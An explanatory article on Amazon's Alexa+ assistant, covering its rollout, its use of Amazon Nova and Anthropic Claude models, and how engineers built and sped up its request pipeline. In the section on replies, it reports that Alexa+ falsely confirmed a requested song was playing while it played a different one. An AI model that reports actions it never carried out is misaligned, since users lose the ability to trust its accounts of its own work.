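# Amazon Nova and Anthropic Claude in Alexa+

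## What Alexa+ is and what Amazon says it runs on

Alexa+ is a voice assistant that Amazon opened to all customers in the United States on 4 February 2026. It succeeds classic Alexa, the assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers, which was introduced in 2014 and matched spoken commands to a fixed set of actions. Alexa+ instead relies on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them converse, plan a task and write instructions for other software. Amazon unveiled Alexa+ in February 2025. From March 2025, people could get early access by joining a waiting list or buying a newer Echo, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026).

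Amazon's launch page (Amazon, 2026) lists three ways to get Alexa+. Members of Prime, the company's delivery and video subscription, get unlimited use for the whole household at no extra charge on Alexa devices, the Alexa.com website and the Alexa app. Everyone else can pay $19.99 a month for the same service, or use a free text chat on the website and in the app, with a limit on use. The monthly subscription comes to about $240 a year, while Prime costs $139, so few people have a reason to buy Alexa+ on its own. GeekWire read the price mainly as a way to show Prime members what their free assistant is worth. Android Authority's *Amazon users now have three ways to access Alexa Plus* (2026) noted that Amazon had begun upgrading some members automatically in mid-January. The assistant was still free with Prime in October, when Hively (2026), in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you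 should know about*, listed Echo Show and Echo Dot devices, tablets, the app and the web as ways to reach it.

The number of people who use Alexa+ is less clear. Amazon says that tens of millions joined early access. The 600 million figure that often appears beside Alexa+ refers to devices. In January 2026 Amazon said that people worldwide had bought more than 600 million Alexa-enabled devices, a total that includes devices whose owners have never tried the new assistant. In the same announcement the company reported twice the conversations, three times the purchases and five times the recipe requests. Daniel Rausch, the vice president in charge of Alexa and Echo, told GeekWire that 76% of what customers do with Alexa+ is unavailable in any other AI, and gave smart home controls, family calendars and restaurant bookings as examples.

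All of these figures come from Amazon, which has not explained in these announcements how it arrived at them. People who join a waiting list are also likely to be keener than average, so conversation may not double in households that Amazon upgraded by default. Retail Dive (2026) reported that executives said on the earnings call for the second quarter of 2026 that shoppers who try Alexa+ join Prime at nearly 25% higher rates. Alexa+ could be causing this, or people already drawn to Amazon's services could be trying both. The 350 million users Amazon mentioned on that call are users of Alexa for Shopping, who are counted separately.

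### One sentence about the models

Amazon's launch page has only one sentence on what Alexa+ runs on. It describes "an entirely new architecture powered by large language models" and says the models come from Amazon Nova and Anthropic. Nova is Amazon's family of models, first released in December 2024. Anthropic is the AI company that makes Claude, and Amazon had invested $8 billion in it by the time it unveiled Alexa+ in 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

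Amazon gives no model version there, and "Claude" covers several models. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 among the recent additions to its cloud service. Amazon also doesn't say how the work is divided between Nova and Claude, so its statement is consistent with Claude handling anywhere from 1% to 99% of requests.

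On 1 September 2026 Amazon revised the page to clarify the price tiers but left the sentence about the models unchanged. The news site Business Insider had published two relevant reports in the meantime. TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026) summarised the first, which cited internal documents showing that Amazon was moving Alexa+ requests from Claude to its own models. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* (2026) relayed the second, which said that Amazon had begun to retire most of its flagship Nova models. Both changes affect what runs Alexa+, but Amazon's sentence would still be accurate as long as Alexa+ used some Nova model and some Claude model.

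Alexa+ may also use models from outside these two families. In a technical post from February 2025, Amazon referred to models "including" Nova and Claude. The trade magazine Chain Store Age puts the total at more than 70 large language models. Amazon's launch page does not give that number, and a total would not show how many of the models routinely handle customers' requests.

### How classic Alexa turned on a light

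The "entirely new architecture" replaced a system that handled commands such as "Alexa, turn on the kitchen light." Engineers outside Amazon know that older system fairly well because Amazon documented it for the developers who built on it.

1. The first word is the wake word, which tells the device that a command is coming. Customers could choose among "Alexa", "Amazon", "Echo" and "Computer", according to Amazon's *Key Terms to Know Before You Start Building Alexa Skills*.
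2. Automatic speech recognition converts the sound into text.
3. Natural language understanding sorts the text into an intent, which represents the action the speaker wants, and slots, which hold the details that vary. Here the intent is to switch something on, and "kitchen light" fills the slot.
4. The system passes the result to a skill, roughly an app for Alexa, which does the work.
5. Speech synthesis turns the reply into Alexa's voice.

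*Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), a paper by Amazon engineers, compares the third step to a line of computer code in which the intent is the function and the slots are its parameters. The command becomes something like TurnOn(kitchen light), which is ready to send to an API, a defined set of commands that one program can use to request an action from another.

In the fourth step, to turn on a lamp, Alexa sends the skill a message that Amazon's documentation calls the TurnOn directive. It contains an identifier for the device the customer has named "kitchen light" and information that authenticates the customer. The skill contacts the lamp, often through the manufacturer's servers, and reports whether the operation succeeded, and Alexa answers the customer accordingly. Amazon still documented this exchange in April 2026, by which time it had begun to call skills "add-ons", so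 the process from the directive onward looks much as it did before the new architecture.

The weak point was the third step, because somebody had to define the possible requests in advance. Amazon defined them for smart home devices. Its *Tutorial* for developers lists two supported commands for a bulb that can only be on or off, "turn on the light" and "turn off the light". For other skills, the developer wrote the phrases. Amazon's *Create Intents, Utterances, and Slots* gives the example of an intent for planning a trip, with samples such as "i want to visit portland" and "i'm driving to portland to go hiking", in which the developer marks the city and the activity as slots.

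Kumar and colleagues describe a system that combined rules compiled from the sample phrases with statistical models. A request worded similarly to a sample could still reach the right intent, but only if that intent was on the list.

The sentence "It looks dark in here" matches none of them. Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa AI, used it as an example in a talk at AWS re:Invent, the conference of Amazon's cloud business. Kazuya published an automatic transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Rupanagudi said most people who heard the remark would get up and look for a light switch. The sentence doesn't specify a device, but Amazon's smart home system can use clues such as device groups to work out which light a customer means. The bigger problem for classic Alexa is that the sentence contains no request. It is literally an observation about a room, and inferring the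 wish for more light requires knowing why people say such things. A developer could add the sentence to the list of samples, along with "I can't see a thing" and "who turned everything off?", but could never list every variation.

The problem got worse as Alexa grew from about 13 skills at its launch in 2014 to more than 25,000 by November 2017. To use a skill made by an outside company, a customer typically had to name it, such as by saying "Open Twitter" before asking for the trending tweets, and could not use Alexa's own functions again until the skill had closed. Users tended to forget both the names of skills and the right way to phrase a request, according to *Efficient Large-Scale Domain Classification with Personalized Attention* (2018), which proposed a neural network that would find the right skill without requiring either. Rupanagudi called the phrasing that customers had to learn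 "Alexa speak".

### What a language model adds, and what it lacks

A language model doesn't rely on a fixed list of intents. It has processed enough writing about people in dark rooms to treat a remark about a dark room as a request for light. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and model providers commonly charge by the token. Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference. Training happens beforehand, but inference happens every time Alexa+ calls a language model, so each call uses Amazon's computing power and makes the customer wait.

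Alexa+ reaches its models through Amazon Bedrock, a product of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Bedrock, which Amazon calls an "inference service", runs models in AWS's data centres, and customers' software sends them text and gets text back. In an October 2026 interview, AWS executive Ruba Borno said Bedrock offered more than a hundred models (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*). The Alexa team is in much the same position as an outside company that rents models there. Brittany Hurst, who manages AWS's relationship with Amazon's devices division, introduced the Alexa presenters at re:Invent as "two of my customers".

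A language model produces text, which cannot switch on a lamp by itself. Amazon wrote in its 2025 technical post that such models are good at conversation but do not inherently support APIs, so its engineers had to build a layer that connects the two. A model can also be wrong about the house it is meant to control. Rupanagudi described one that inferred from the dark room that a lamp would help, then tried to turn on a lamp the household does not own. To address this, Amazon grouped the available actions into components it calls experts. *Amazon's Next-Gen Voice Assistant* defines these as groups of systems, APIs and instructions; one might handle reminders and another music.

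### Two decisions with one name

In accounts of Alexa+, "routing" can mean choosing either an expert or a model, partly because Amazon's own material uses the word both ways. Luu Tran, an engineer who spoke alongside Rupanagudi, used it for the choice of an expert. His example was a request to be told if a dog named Daisy has not been fed by noon, which might belong to the notification, reminder or calendar expert. In the 2025 technical post, the "routing system" matches each request with a model, such as Nova or Claude. AWS's *Next-Generation Personal Assistant* makes the distinction less clear by describing Alexa+ as routing a request to a "specialized model or AI service".

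Expert selection determines what kind of task a request is and which component should carry it out. Model selection determines which model processes the request, which need not be a language model. Tran said that a language model isn't needed to understand "Alexa, stop", and that Alexa+ still uses many smaller, single-purpose models.

The choice of expert and the choice of model can vary independently. For "turn on the kitchen light", the right expert is the one for smart home devices, whether a Nova model or a Claude model processes the request. But in Alexa+ a language model selects the expert, so the system must first choose a model for that step. Tran described further rounds of inference after it, to pick the API and fill in its parameters. If different models handled different rounds, a single request could count toward both Nova and Claude. A statement that one of them "handles" some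 percentage of requests therefore means little without a definition of "handles".

### Where the information comes from

Amazon's public statements are the best source for what the company will stand behind, but it wrote most of them to promote a product. The re:Invent talk explains how the system works in far more detail, but the engineers spoke of "vendors" and "model providers" and did not say which techniques they applied to Nova and which to Claude. The transcript also has errors typical of automatic transcription, such as "Pringle scan" for "Pringles can", so its exact wording deserves some caution.

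Much of the information about how Amazon divides work between the models comes from reporting that Amazon did not initiate. The documents that Business Insider obtained date from late 2025 to early 2026. Internal documents can include details that a company leaves out of its announcements, but these cover only a few months of planning, and Amazon may have changed its plans since. Business Insider attributed its account of the retirement of Nova models to unnamed people familiar with the matter, so readers cannot tell how close those people were to the decision or what they stood to gain by talking.

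## How Alexa came to use both Amazon's and Anthropic's models

In September 2023, Amazon planned to run the new Alexa on its own language model, which it said it had custom-built for voice. Amazon didn't mention Anthropic when it introduced the model, although it announced a $4 billion investment in the company the same month. When Amazon unveiled Alexa+ in February 2025, the assistant used models from both companies. Good evidence supports part of the common view that Claude rescued a failed in-house project, but other parts rely on anonymous sources.

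David Limp, then Amazon's head of devices, demonstrated the in-house model on 20 September 2023 in Arlington, Virginia. According to Amazon's (2023) live blog, he chatted with Alexa about college football and asked for its favourite team, and it named the Seattle Seahawks. Several times he turned to the audience, then resumed the conversation without saying "Alexa" again. Amazon promised US customers a free preview "soon" on Echo devices going back to the 2014 original.

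Connecting such a model to the real world was harder than having it chat about football. Charlie French, Amazon's director of smart home, told the same audience it was "incredibly difficult". The model had to work with whatever devices a household owned and whatever names people had given them, and then call the right API.

### What former employees said about the delay

Nine months later, the general public still had no preview. More than a dozen former employees told the business magazine Fortune why, speaking anonymously because they had signed agreements not to disclose or disparage (Goldman, 2024, *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI*). One said the new Alexa had failed Amazon's "go/no-go criteria" for release.

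One problem was a shortage of suitable training data. Amazon had years of spoken commands, but people had given them in the clipped style that classic Alexa required, which made them poor examples for teaching a model to converse. The teams had to generate artificial dialogues instead. A former research scientist on the project said that Amazon had trained the model on 3 trillion tokens, while Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion. Amazon's model was also larger, with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) against 70 billion, so it had about 30 training tokens per parameter, compared with more than 210 for Meta's. The scientist is the only source for the figures on Amazon's model. He blamed part of the shortage of good examples on Amazon's insistence on using its own staff to label data, which he called very slow.

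Two people told Fortune that the Alexa team also lacked the newest Nvidia chips, and the scientist said that most of its chips were A100s, the generation before the H100. Amazon replied that it had access to hundreds of thousands of graphics processors and other AI chips. Both statements could be true, since Amazon's total doesn't show how many chips the Alexa team had.

The internal rivalry was partly technical. Each of Alexa's large divisions, such as Home and Music, wanted to fine-tune the shared model, which means training it further on examples of the division's own tasks. When Music did this after Home, the model could get worse at controlling lights, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A machine learning scientist from the Home division said that finding a balance for 12 divisions was "almost a lottery". The separate experts in Alexa+ should reduce this conflict because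 a team can change its own expert without retraining a shared model.

A former manager thought Amazon would have to run the old and new systems side by side for a while. He said that when Amazon laid him off in November 2023, the message inside the company was still to abandon the old Alexa model entirely. In the end Alexa+ kept many smaller, single-purpose models for simple commands.

Former employees told Fortune that concerns about data privacy had kept Alexa's language model team from using Claude, and some also blamed internal politics. Amazon's spokeswoman called the privacy claim false and described the former employees' information as "dated", though many had left within the previous six months. She declined to provide evidence of how the new Alexa was using Claude. Many of the former employees said they had left partly because they doubted the product would ever be ready, so Fortune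 may have heard from the project's more pessimistic staff.

### The turn to Claude

Reuters (2024) reported on 30 August that Claude would be the main model in the new Alexa, which Amazon then planned to release in October. Five anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the strategy said that Amazon had turned to Claude because it performed better than the company's own models. Only one of them gave the most widely repeated detail, that early in-house versions sometimes took six or seven seconds to acknowledge a request and reply.

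Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Claude would be the main model. Its spokeswoman said of the models behind Alexa, "We start with those built by Amazon," and added that the company also used partners' models and would continue to. The only Amazon model she named was Titan, which preceded Nova. Anthropic declined to comment.

Amazon did not release the new Alexa in October. Engadget's *Amazon reportedly bumped back its AI-powered Alexa to next year* relayed a Bloomberg report that Amazon had moved the launch to 2025 and closed the test version of the 2023 chat feature. It also cited The Verge's reporting that the new Alexa was more likely than the old one to fail at basic tasks such as setting a timer.

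Better evidence from this period comes from internal Amazon documents. *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot* (Del Rey, 2024), published in Fortune, describes more than a dozen pages of them, dated August to early November 2024. Employees wrote in a November memo that latency, the delay between a request and the response, "remains a critical issue". Test users gave the new Alexa an average satisfaction score of 4.57 out of 7, below Amazon's target of 5.5. The company had missed at least three dates for announcing the product that year, the last of which was 14 November.

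If Reuters was right about Claude, the delays continued for months after Amazon had chosen it. The memo, as Del Rey described it, doesn't identify the model testers were using, so it can't show that Claude was slow. But it makes it less likely that Amazon's own models alone caused the long waits. Amazon's spokeswoman told Fortune that some of the plans in the documents didn't reflect what the company would eventually offer, but wouldn't say which.

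### Why Amazon built Nova anyway

Amazon released the first Nova models in December 2024, about three months after the Reuters report. Three of them produce text. Micro, the fastest, accepts only text, while the larger Lite and Pro also accept images and video. A fourth text-producing model, Premier, was due in early 2025.

In its announcement, Amazon (2024) said Nova was for "internal and external builders", meaning its own teams and its cloud customers. It said the three models cost at least 75% less than the best performers in their classes on Bedrock. For a voice assistant, speed matters as much as price. Amazon put Micro's output at 210 tokens per second, so a spoken reply of 40 tokens would take about a fifth of a second to generate once the model had started.

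Nova did less well against Claude in Amazon's own tests. Nova Pro equalled or beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 9 of 20 benchmarks. Amazon counted two models as equal whenever the margins of error around their scores overlapped, so Claude had a clear lead on the other 11. The smaller Nova Lite equalled or beat Anthropic's smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 10 of 12 benchmarks.

Rohit Prasad, Alexa's former head scientist, became Amazon's head of AI shortly before the 2023 demonstration and held that job until Amazon announced his departure in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In an interview for Goldman's *Amazon's new Nova models are part of its master plan* (2024), he explained why Amazon wanted its own models when it had Anthropic as a partner. He pointed to "urgent" needs inside the company, especially video. Prime Video wanted to produce recaps of past seasons, and the advertising business wanted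 to generate videos. To his knowledge, Anthropic offered no model that could generate video.

Video is only a partial explanation, because it doesn't explain why Amazon built a model like Micro. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, gave a broader explanation when he introduced Nova. He said that internal teams had asked for lower latency, lower cost and the ability to fine-tune, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches Amazon Nova foundation models in commoditization play*. Goldman's own interpretation was that Amazon did not want to depend on Anthropic or any other outside company, and that it would struggle to lower prices for cloud customers if it sold only Anthropic's models. Prasad did not give her either motive.

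Prasad told Goldman that every team at Amazon could use Nova, including the one rebuilding Alexa. Jassy said at the conference that the new Alexa would use multiple models. According to GeekWire, he also said that Amazon's models had made "a tremendous amount of progress in the last four to five months". That period began around July or August 2024, so the people who told Reuters in August that Claude was better were probably comparing it with weaker models than the ones Amazon released in December.

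The new models did not immediately make Alexa ready. In January 2025, Prasad said Alexa still had to overcome hallucinations (made-up answers), slow responses and unreliability, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon races to transplant Alexa's 'brain' with generative AI* (2025). He said hallucinations had to be "close to zero" and called them an open problem for the industry.

### What the companies said in February 2025

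Panos Panay, who had succeeded Limp, unveiled Alexa+ in New York on 26 February 2025. In a technical post that day, Amazon described an architecture that connects "a variety of large language models" from Bedrock, including Nova and Claude, rather than the single custom-built model it had presented before. According to a summary by TipRanks, Daniel Rausch told the audience that the system was "model-agnostic", meaning that it could pick whichever model suited a task.

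Amazon also wrote that it had optimised each model in the system to reflect Alexa's personality, but it didn't explain whether it did this through further training or written instructions. The aim was for Alexa to sound the same whichever company's model wrote the reply. Customers who can't hear a difference have no easy way to tell how often each model is used.

Anthropic said in a four-paragraph statement that Claude models were "helping power" Alexa+ through Bedrock, and that teams from the two companies had worked closely "throughout the past year". Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, had led a team that helped Amazon get the most out of Claude. Anthropic also said that Alexa+ could benefit from Claude's resistance to jailbreaking, the practice of wording requests so that a model ignores its safety rules. That resistance matters for a speaker that children and visitors can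 talk to, but Anthropic gave no test results for Claude inside Alexa+. The statement didn't name a version of Claude or mention Nova.

If "the past year" means twelve months, the joint work began around February 2024, about four months before Fortune published the claim that Alexa's language model team couldn't use Claude. The former employees may have left before the policy changed, or Amazon may have kept Claude from the group building its own model while other Alexa staff worked with Anthropic. Either way, Anthropic's statement gives some support to Amazon's denial, at least for Alexa as a whole.

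Neither Anthropic nor Amazon said how much of the work Claude did, and within days Amazon publicly disputed a report about Claude's share, as NBC Miami noted.

### Did Claude rescue Alexa?

The product Amazon showed in 2023 did not reach customers as planned. Amazon promised a preview "soon" and then took 17 months to unveil a successor with a different design. It never called the first attempt a failure, and told Fortune in 2024 that it was still testing the chat feature with small groups of customers.

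The weakness of Amazon's language model is only one explanation for the delay. Day and Gurman (2025), in *Amazon unveils its long-awaited AI version of the Alexa voice assistant*, attributed the delay partly to generative AI's tendency to state false information confidently. They also reported that Amazon had designed Alexa's software to fetch prewritten answers from a database, and that some gadgets stopped working when engineers tried to switch them to AI in internal tests. A better model could help with false answers, but engineers would still have had to fix the gadgets. Documents that Fortune obtained show that in August 2024 Amazon expected the new Alexa to launch with just over 300 skills, compared with about 100,000 on classic Alexa, and no language model could supply the missing skills by itself.

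The claim that Amazon chose Claude because its own models fell short rests mainly on five unnamed sources cited by Reuters. It is plausible, because five people with direct knowledge are a fairly strong basis for a news report, and Amazon's own benchmarks several months later showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead of Nova Pro on most tests. But those benchmarks did not measure how well a model works as a home assistant, and neither company gave this reason for choosing Claude in its statements at the unveiling. Amazon could also have wanted Claude for particular tasks while it improved its own models for others.

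Nova was part of Alexa+ from the day Amazon unveiled the assistant, so calling the in-house effort a failure is also incomplete. Prasad's team was "heavily involved" in the new Alexa in December 2024, according to Del Rey in *Amazon's top AI exec says industry concerns … are overblown* (2024). In *Hey Alexa—Amazon may be teaming up with OpenAI* (2026), Goldman described a shift to "a more hybrid approach", which fits the record better than saying that one company's models replaced the other's.

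The claim that Claude solved the problem is poorly supported. No published test compares the new Alexa before and after Amazon added Claude, and by the unveiling Amazon had also added Nova and rebuilt much of the surrounding software, so outsiders can't tell which change helped most. Some of the old problems also remained after these changes. Goldman quoted a software engineer who was testing unreleased Alexa+ features in October 2025. The engineer had asked the assistant to turn off a light, but it switched off the whole power strip, including an aquarium filter, and the engineer's fish died.

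## How a spoken request becomes an action

The engineer whose fish died had asked Alexa+ to turn off one light. At re:Invent in 2025, Amazon's engineers explained the system with a much harder request. Sai Rupanagudi had asked Alexa+ to let him know if his golden retriever, Daisy, was not fed by noon. Somebody comes by to feed her while the family is at work, and a camera from Ring, Amazon's home security brand, points toward her bowl. Rupanagudi said he gets a notification on any day when nobody comes in time.

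Alexa+ has to set up a rule and acknowledge it within a couple of seconds, then apply it every day. In the talk, the engineers named the main steps but didn't show the prompts (the text the model receives) or the API calls.

### From the wake word to the reply

Alexa+, like classic Alexa, begins by turning sound into text. Two automatic transcripts of the talk, both published by Kazuya, show how this step can go wrong. The camera points toward Daisy's food bowl in one transcript and toward a "football field" in the other. A similar mistake in transcribing a request would give every later step the wrong words.

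Next, the system loads context. The prompt must identify Daisy as this household's dog and list the family's cameras. If the camera is missing from the prompt, the model might set a plain reminder for noon or invent a camera. Luu Tran gave the example of a model that acts as if a home with 5 speakers has 67, then tries to play music on one that doesn't exist. Context can also be missing for no obvious reason. In Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025), Daniel Wroclawski described adding a motorised kitchen curtain to the Alexa app. Alexa+ failed to recognise it for weeks, then suddenly began to control it.

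A language model then selects the expert. Tran thought this was probably the most important and difficult step, because the system can hardly recover from a wrong choice. For instance, if the model picked the calendar expert instead of the reminder expert, Alexa+ might add a noon appointment to feed Daisy and never check the bowl, even if every later step worked correctly.

Each expert offers several APIs, so the model also has to choose among them. Suppose the reminder expert has one API for reminders at a fixed time and another for reminders that depend on a condition. The first would send Rupanagudi a message every day at noon, whether or not Daisy had eaten.

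The model also has to fill in the API's parameters. Tran listed the time, the condition, the frequency, the recipient and the wording of the message. Noon depends on the time zone, a rule that runs only once won't work on the second day, and a notification on the kitchen speaker won't reach a family that is at work. Wroclawski seems to have had this kind of error when he ordered an Uber. Alexa+ got both his home address and his destination wrong. It gave the correct home address when he asked for it, so the system evidently had that address but didn't use it in the booking.

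Executing a lamp command takes a single message and a report of whether it worked, but executing the rule about Daisy continues for as long as the rule exists. Each day the system has to look for a cream-coloured golden retriever eating before noon, and send a notification if it finds none. If Daisy eats just outside the picture, the owner gets a false alarm and makes an unnecessary phone call. If the system mistakes a sniff at an empty bowl for a meal, it sends nothing, just as it does when Daisy has eaten, so the owner might not notice the error. The engineers didn't report how often either mistake happens.

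The last step is the reply, which should match what the system has done. However, a language model can write a confirmation of something that never happened. In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, the technology reviewer David Pogue describes asking for Dave Brubeck's "Take Five" and getting a different song. When he complained, Alexa+ said that "Take Five" was now playing, but played another wrong song.

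### How small errors add up

Tran warned that errors compound in a system with so many steps. He gave no accuracy figures, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a request needs four steps (choosing the expert, the API and the parameters, then executing the call), each step is right 98% of the time, and any mistake makes the request fail. If the errors are independent, all four steps would be right about 92% of the time (0.98⁴), and roughly one request in 13 would fail.

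| Illustration: accuracy of each step | Two steps | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 98% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 96% |

Real errors are probably not independent. An oddly worded request could confuse the model at several steps, so the same number of errors would affect fewer requests, and the overall success rate would be above 92%, though never above 98%. If errors were independent, Amazon would need each step to be right about 99.5% of the time to get 98% of four-step requests right, which is a quarter as many mistakes per step as at 98%.

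### Why more instructions made it worse

Tran's team first tried to raise accuracy by adding examples to the prompt. Each one paired something a customer might say with the API call that should follow. This helped, so when the engineers found a bug, they added another example. Eventually the additions made accuracy worse.

Tran gave several reasons. A model that sees many examples may follow them too closely and mishandle slightly different requests. He called this overfitting, though researchers normally use that term for a model that has learned its training data too specifically. A long prompt can also distract the model from the part that matters, and an example that fixed one bug sometimes contradicted an example for another. The team eventually removed many of the examples.

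Irrelevant context caused similar problems. A list of the household's lights helped when a customer said "turn on the lights" but made the model less accurate when the customer asked for music. Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon, because a fix in one place caused a problem in another. Alexa's Home and Music divisions had clashed similarly over the earlier shared model. Separate experts don't remove the problem entirely, because the model that selects an expert still has to choose among all of them.

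The engineers got better results after they redesigned the APIs so that the model could tell what each was for without examples. Once an API had a name like "create reminder", even a short instruction to use it for creating reminders lowered accuracy, although the instruction was correct. Tran's explanation was that the instruction adds to the overload and encourages overfitting.

He presented these findings as lessons from earlier, weaker models, and he gave no measurements from before and after the changes. Newer models may cope better with long prompts, but they also have to choose among a growing number of options. In July 2026 Amazon introduced tools that let smart home brands connect more of their products' features to Alexa+, according to Mehrotra (2026), in *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful*. Each new feature that customers can ask for is also another option the model could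 confuse with the rest.

### How Amazon cut the delay

In an early internal demonstration, Alexa+ took more than 30 seconds to play a song. Daniel Rausch called the delay "excruciating", according to The Star's *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025), a column first published in The New York Times. He said the models were slow when they had to follow a deep set of instructions. A chatbot user can read an answer as it appears, but someone who asks for a light has to wait until it turns on.

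The engineers started with techniques that software teams used long before language models:

- **Prefetching** loads information before the system needs it. As soon as Alexa+ detects the wake word, it can look up the customer's account and the device's time zone, which it will need to interpret "noon".
- **Streaming** begins a step before the previous one has finished. After hearing only "let me know when", the system can already start looking for an expert that handles such requests, such as the reminder expert.
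- **Parallel calls** run at the same time when none of them depends on another's result.

Alexa+ can't run two calls in parallel when one depends on the result of the other. In Amazon's example, a customer asks Alexa+ to book lunch and text the plan to a friend. Alexa+ can't text the time of the lunch until the restaurant has confirmed it.

These methods helped, but inference still caused the most delay. Tran said that with the models his team used, generating an output token took "multiple orders of magnitude" longer than processing an input token, which means at least a hundred times as long. A model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to generate an answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Cutting words from the output could therefore save far more time than cutting the same number from the prompt.

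This made the extra time for written-out reasoning hard to justify. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes down intermediate steps before it answers, for example that the customer wants a reminder and that it therefore needs the reminder expert's APIs. Tran acknowledged that this can improve accuracy, and his team found it useful for finding bugs, but he advised against leaving it on in a live product. Amazon gave up the possible gain in accuracy to avoid the delay. At Nova Micro's reported 210 tokens per second, 100 tokens of reasoning take roughly half a second. If the model wrote that much at each of four steps, the customer would wait almost two extra seconds, about the whole time Rupanagudi allowed for a reply.

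### Reusing and shortening the prompt

Much of the prompt is the same for every request. Prompt caching stores the model's processing of this repeated text and reuses it, which saves computation and money. Tran said that no ready-made version existed when his team started, so his team had to invent one with AWS and the companies that supplied the models. By the time of the talk, caching was standard in almost all models.

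Caching works only if the repeated text comes first. The model's processing of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a single difference near the beginning makes everything after it unusable. For the Daisy request, a prompt that follows this rule might have four parts:

1. Instructions on what Alexa is and how it should behave, which are the same for everyone.
2. The list of experts, which changes only when Amazon updates it.
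3. Facts about the household, including Daisy and the camera.
4. The request itself.

If the facts about the household came first, the system couldn't reuse the cached instructions for anyone else. But the fastest order isn't necessarily the most accurate. Tran said that models give somewhat more weight to instructions near the end of a prompt, so the general rules at the beginning may have less influence than the engineers want. The engineers had to consider both speed and accuracy when they arranged the text.

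They also shortened the prompt, which Tran called minification. Software usually identifies each device by a long string of characters so that no two devices share one. A short name is enough to distinguish the devices in one home, so the system can replace the camera's identifier with something like "cam1" before the model receives the prompt, and restore the original before calling the API. This also helps caching, because long identifiers differ between customers and would make otherwise identical requests look different.

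Minification is harder with several models because each splits text into tokens in its own way. Tran said that even two versions from the same supplier can differ. A prompt that Amazon has trimmed for Nova may therefore use more tokens in Claude, or even in the next version of Nova.

The engineers sometimes asked a language model how to make its instructions clearer and shorter. Tran called this "instruction tuning", although researchers generally use that term for training a model to follow instructions.

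### Fewer trips to the model

According to Tran, by far the biggest improvement came from calling the language model fewer times. The engineers did this by merging sequences of small APIs into larger ones. With small APIs, a model setting up the Daisy rule might need four separate calls to find the camera, define the condition, set the schedule and choose the recipient. A single API for "notify this person if the camera has not seen this by this time" could take all of those details at once. If each round of inference took half a second, the change would cut the total from two seconds to half a second. The half-second figure is illustrative, as Amazon hasn't published how long a round takes.

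Fewer rounds also leave fewer chances for errors to compound, so larger APIs, unlike dropping written-out reasoning, can improve both speed and accuracy. But the model has to get more parameters right at once. A large API also suits only the combinations of actions its designers expected, which is the kind of limit Alexa+ was supposed to escape. Tran didn't discuss how his team dealt with this.

The engineers also trained suppliers' models further on the kinds of requests Alexa+ receives. They used speculative execution, in which the system starts working from a fast model's prediction while a slower, more accurate model checks it.

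The public version remained slow for some requests. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quoted a test by The Verge in autumn 2025 in which lights and thermostats responded fast enough but some requests took up to 15 seconds. The reviewer assumed that the lights were quick because of local connections, in which case their speed would be little evidence of how fast the language models are. In June 2026, Notebookcheck's *Alexa+, the Liar?* described waits of a few seconds on older Echo devices even for simple instructions. The same month, Moauro (2026) called speed the assistant's weak point in *Alexa+ alla prova*. Newer Echos contain Amazon chips that process speech on the device, according to AWS, so part of the delay may depend on the customer's hardware.

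### Where the facts come from

A model's training data stops at some date and contains nothing about Daisy. For current events and household facts, Alexa+ uses grounding, which means basing an answer on information from a reliable source. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches for relevant material, adds it to the prompt and has the model answer from it.

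Amazon made agreements with the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 other outlets for news. For information about the household, it has its own records of what customers have bought, listened to and watched, their addresses and how they prefer to pay (Amazon, 2025). People can add facts by telling Alexa+ about a child's diet, for example, or by forwarding emails from a school. The assistant needs a great deal of personal data to be this useful. When Pogue reported his problems, Amazon's engineers went through his whole Alexa+ history with his permission.

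Grounding works at least some of the time. When Pogue asked for the latest number of cases in an outbreak of cyclospora, an intestinal parasite, Alexa+ gave a correct figure that was too recent to have come from older training data. It also found him a suitable train to New York.

But retrieval does not guarantee the model will use the right information. Alexa+ told Pogue that a MacBook Neo cost $639 while the Echo's screen showed Amazon's own listing at $696. It also gave directions to buttons that don't exist in the Alexa app. Wroclawski uploaded a photo of his mother's apple pie recipe, and Alexa+ repeated the ingredients and measurements exactly, but two weeks later it couldn't find the recipe until he prompted it further.

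Notebookcheck's reviewer asked Alexa+ how deep Austria's Lake Neufeld is. It said only a few metres, but the lake is 24 metres deep. He suspected that it had confused the lake with the shallower Lake Neusiedl. The app's chat gave him the right answer every time he asked. Chance variation in the model's output could explain the difference, or Alexa+ may process spoken and typed questions differently. Classic Alexa might have said that it didn't know, which is less likely to mislead a listener than a confident wrong answer.

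### Services without an API

The experts rely on APIs, but many businesses don't offer one, or offer one that covers only some of what a customer might want. Amazon's solution is to have Alexa+ use a website as a person would. In Amazon's example, a customer's oven is broken, and Alexa+ would find a repairer through the home services site Thumbtack, log in, arrange the visit and report back, without the customer supervising.

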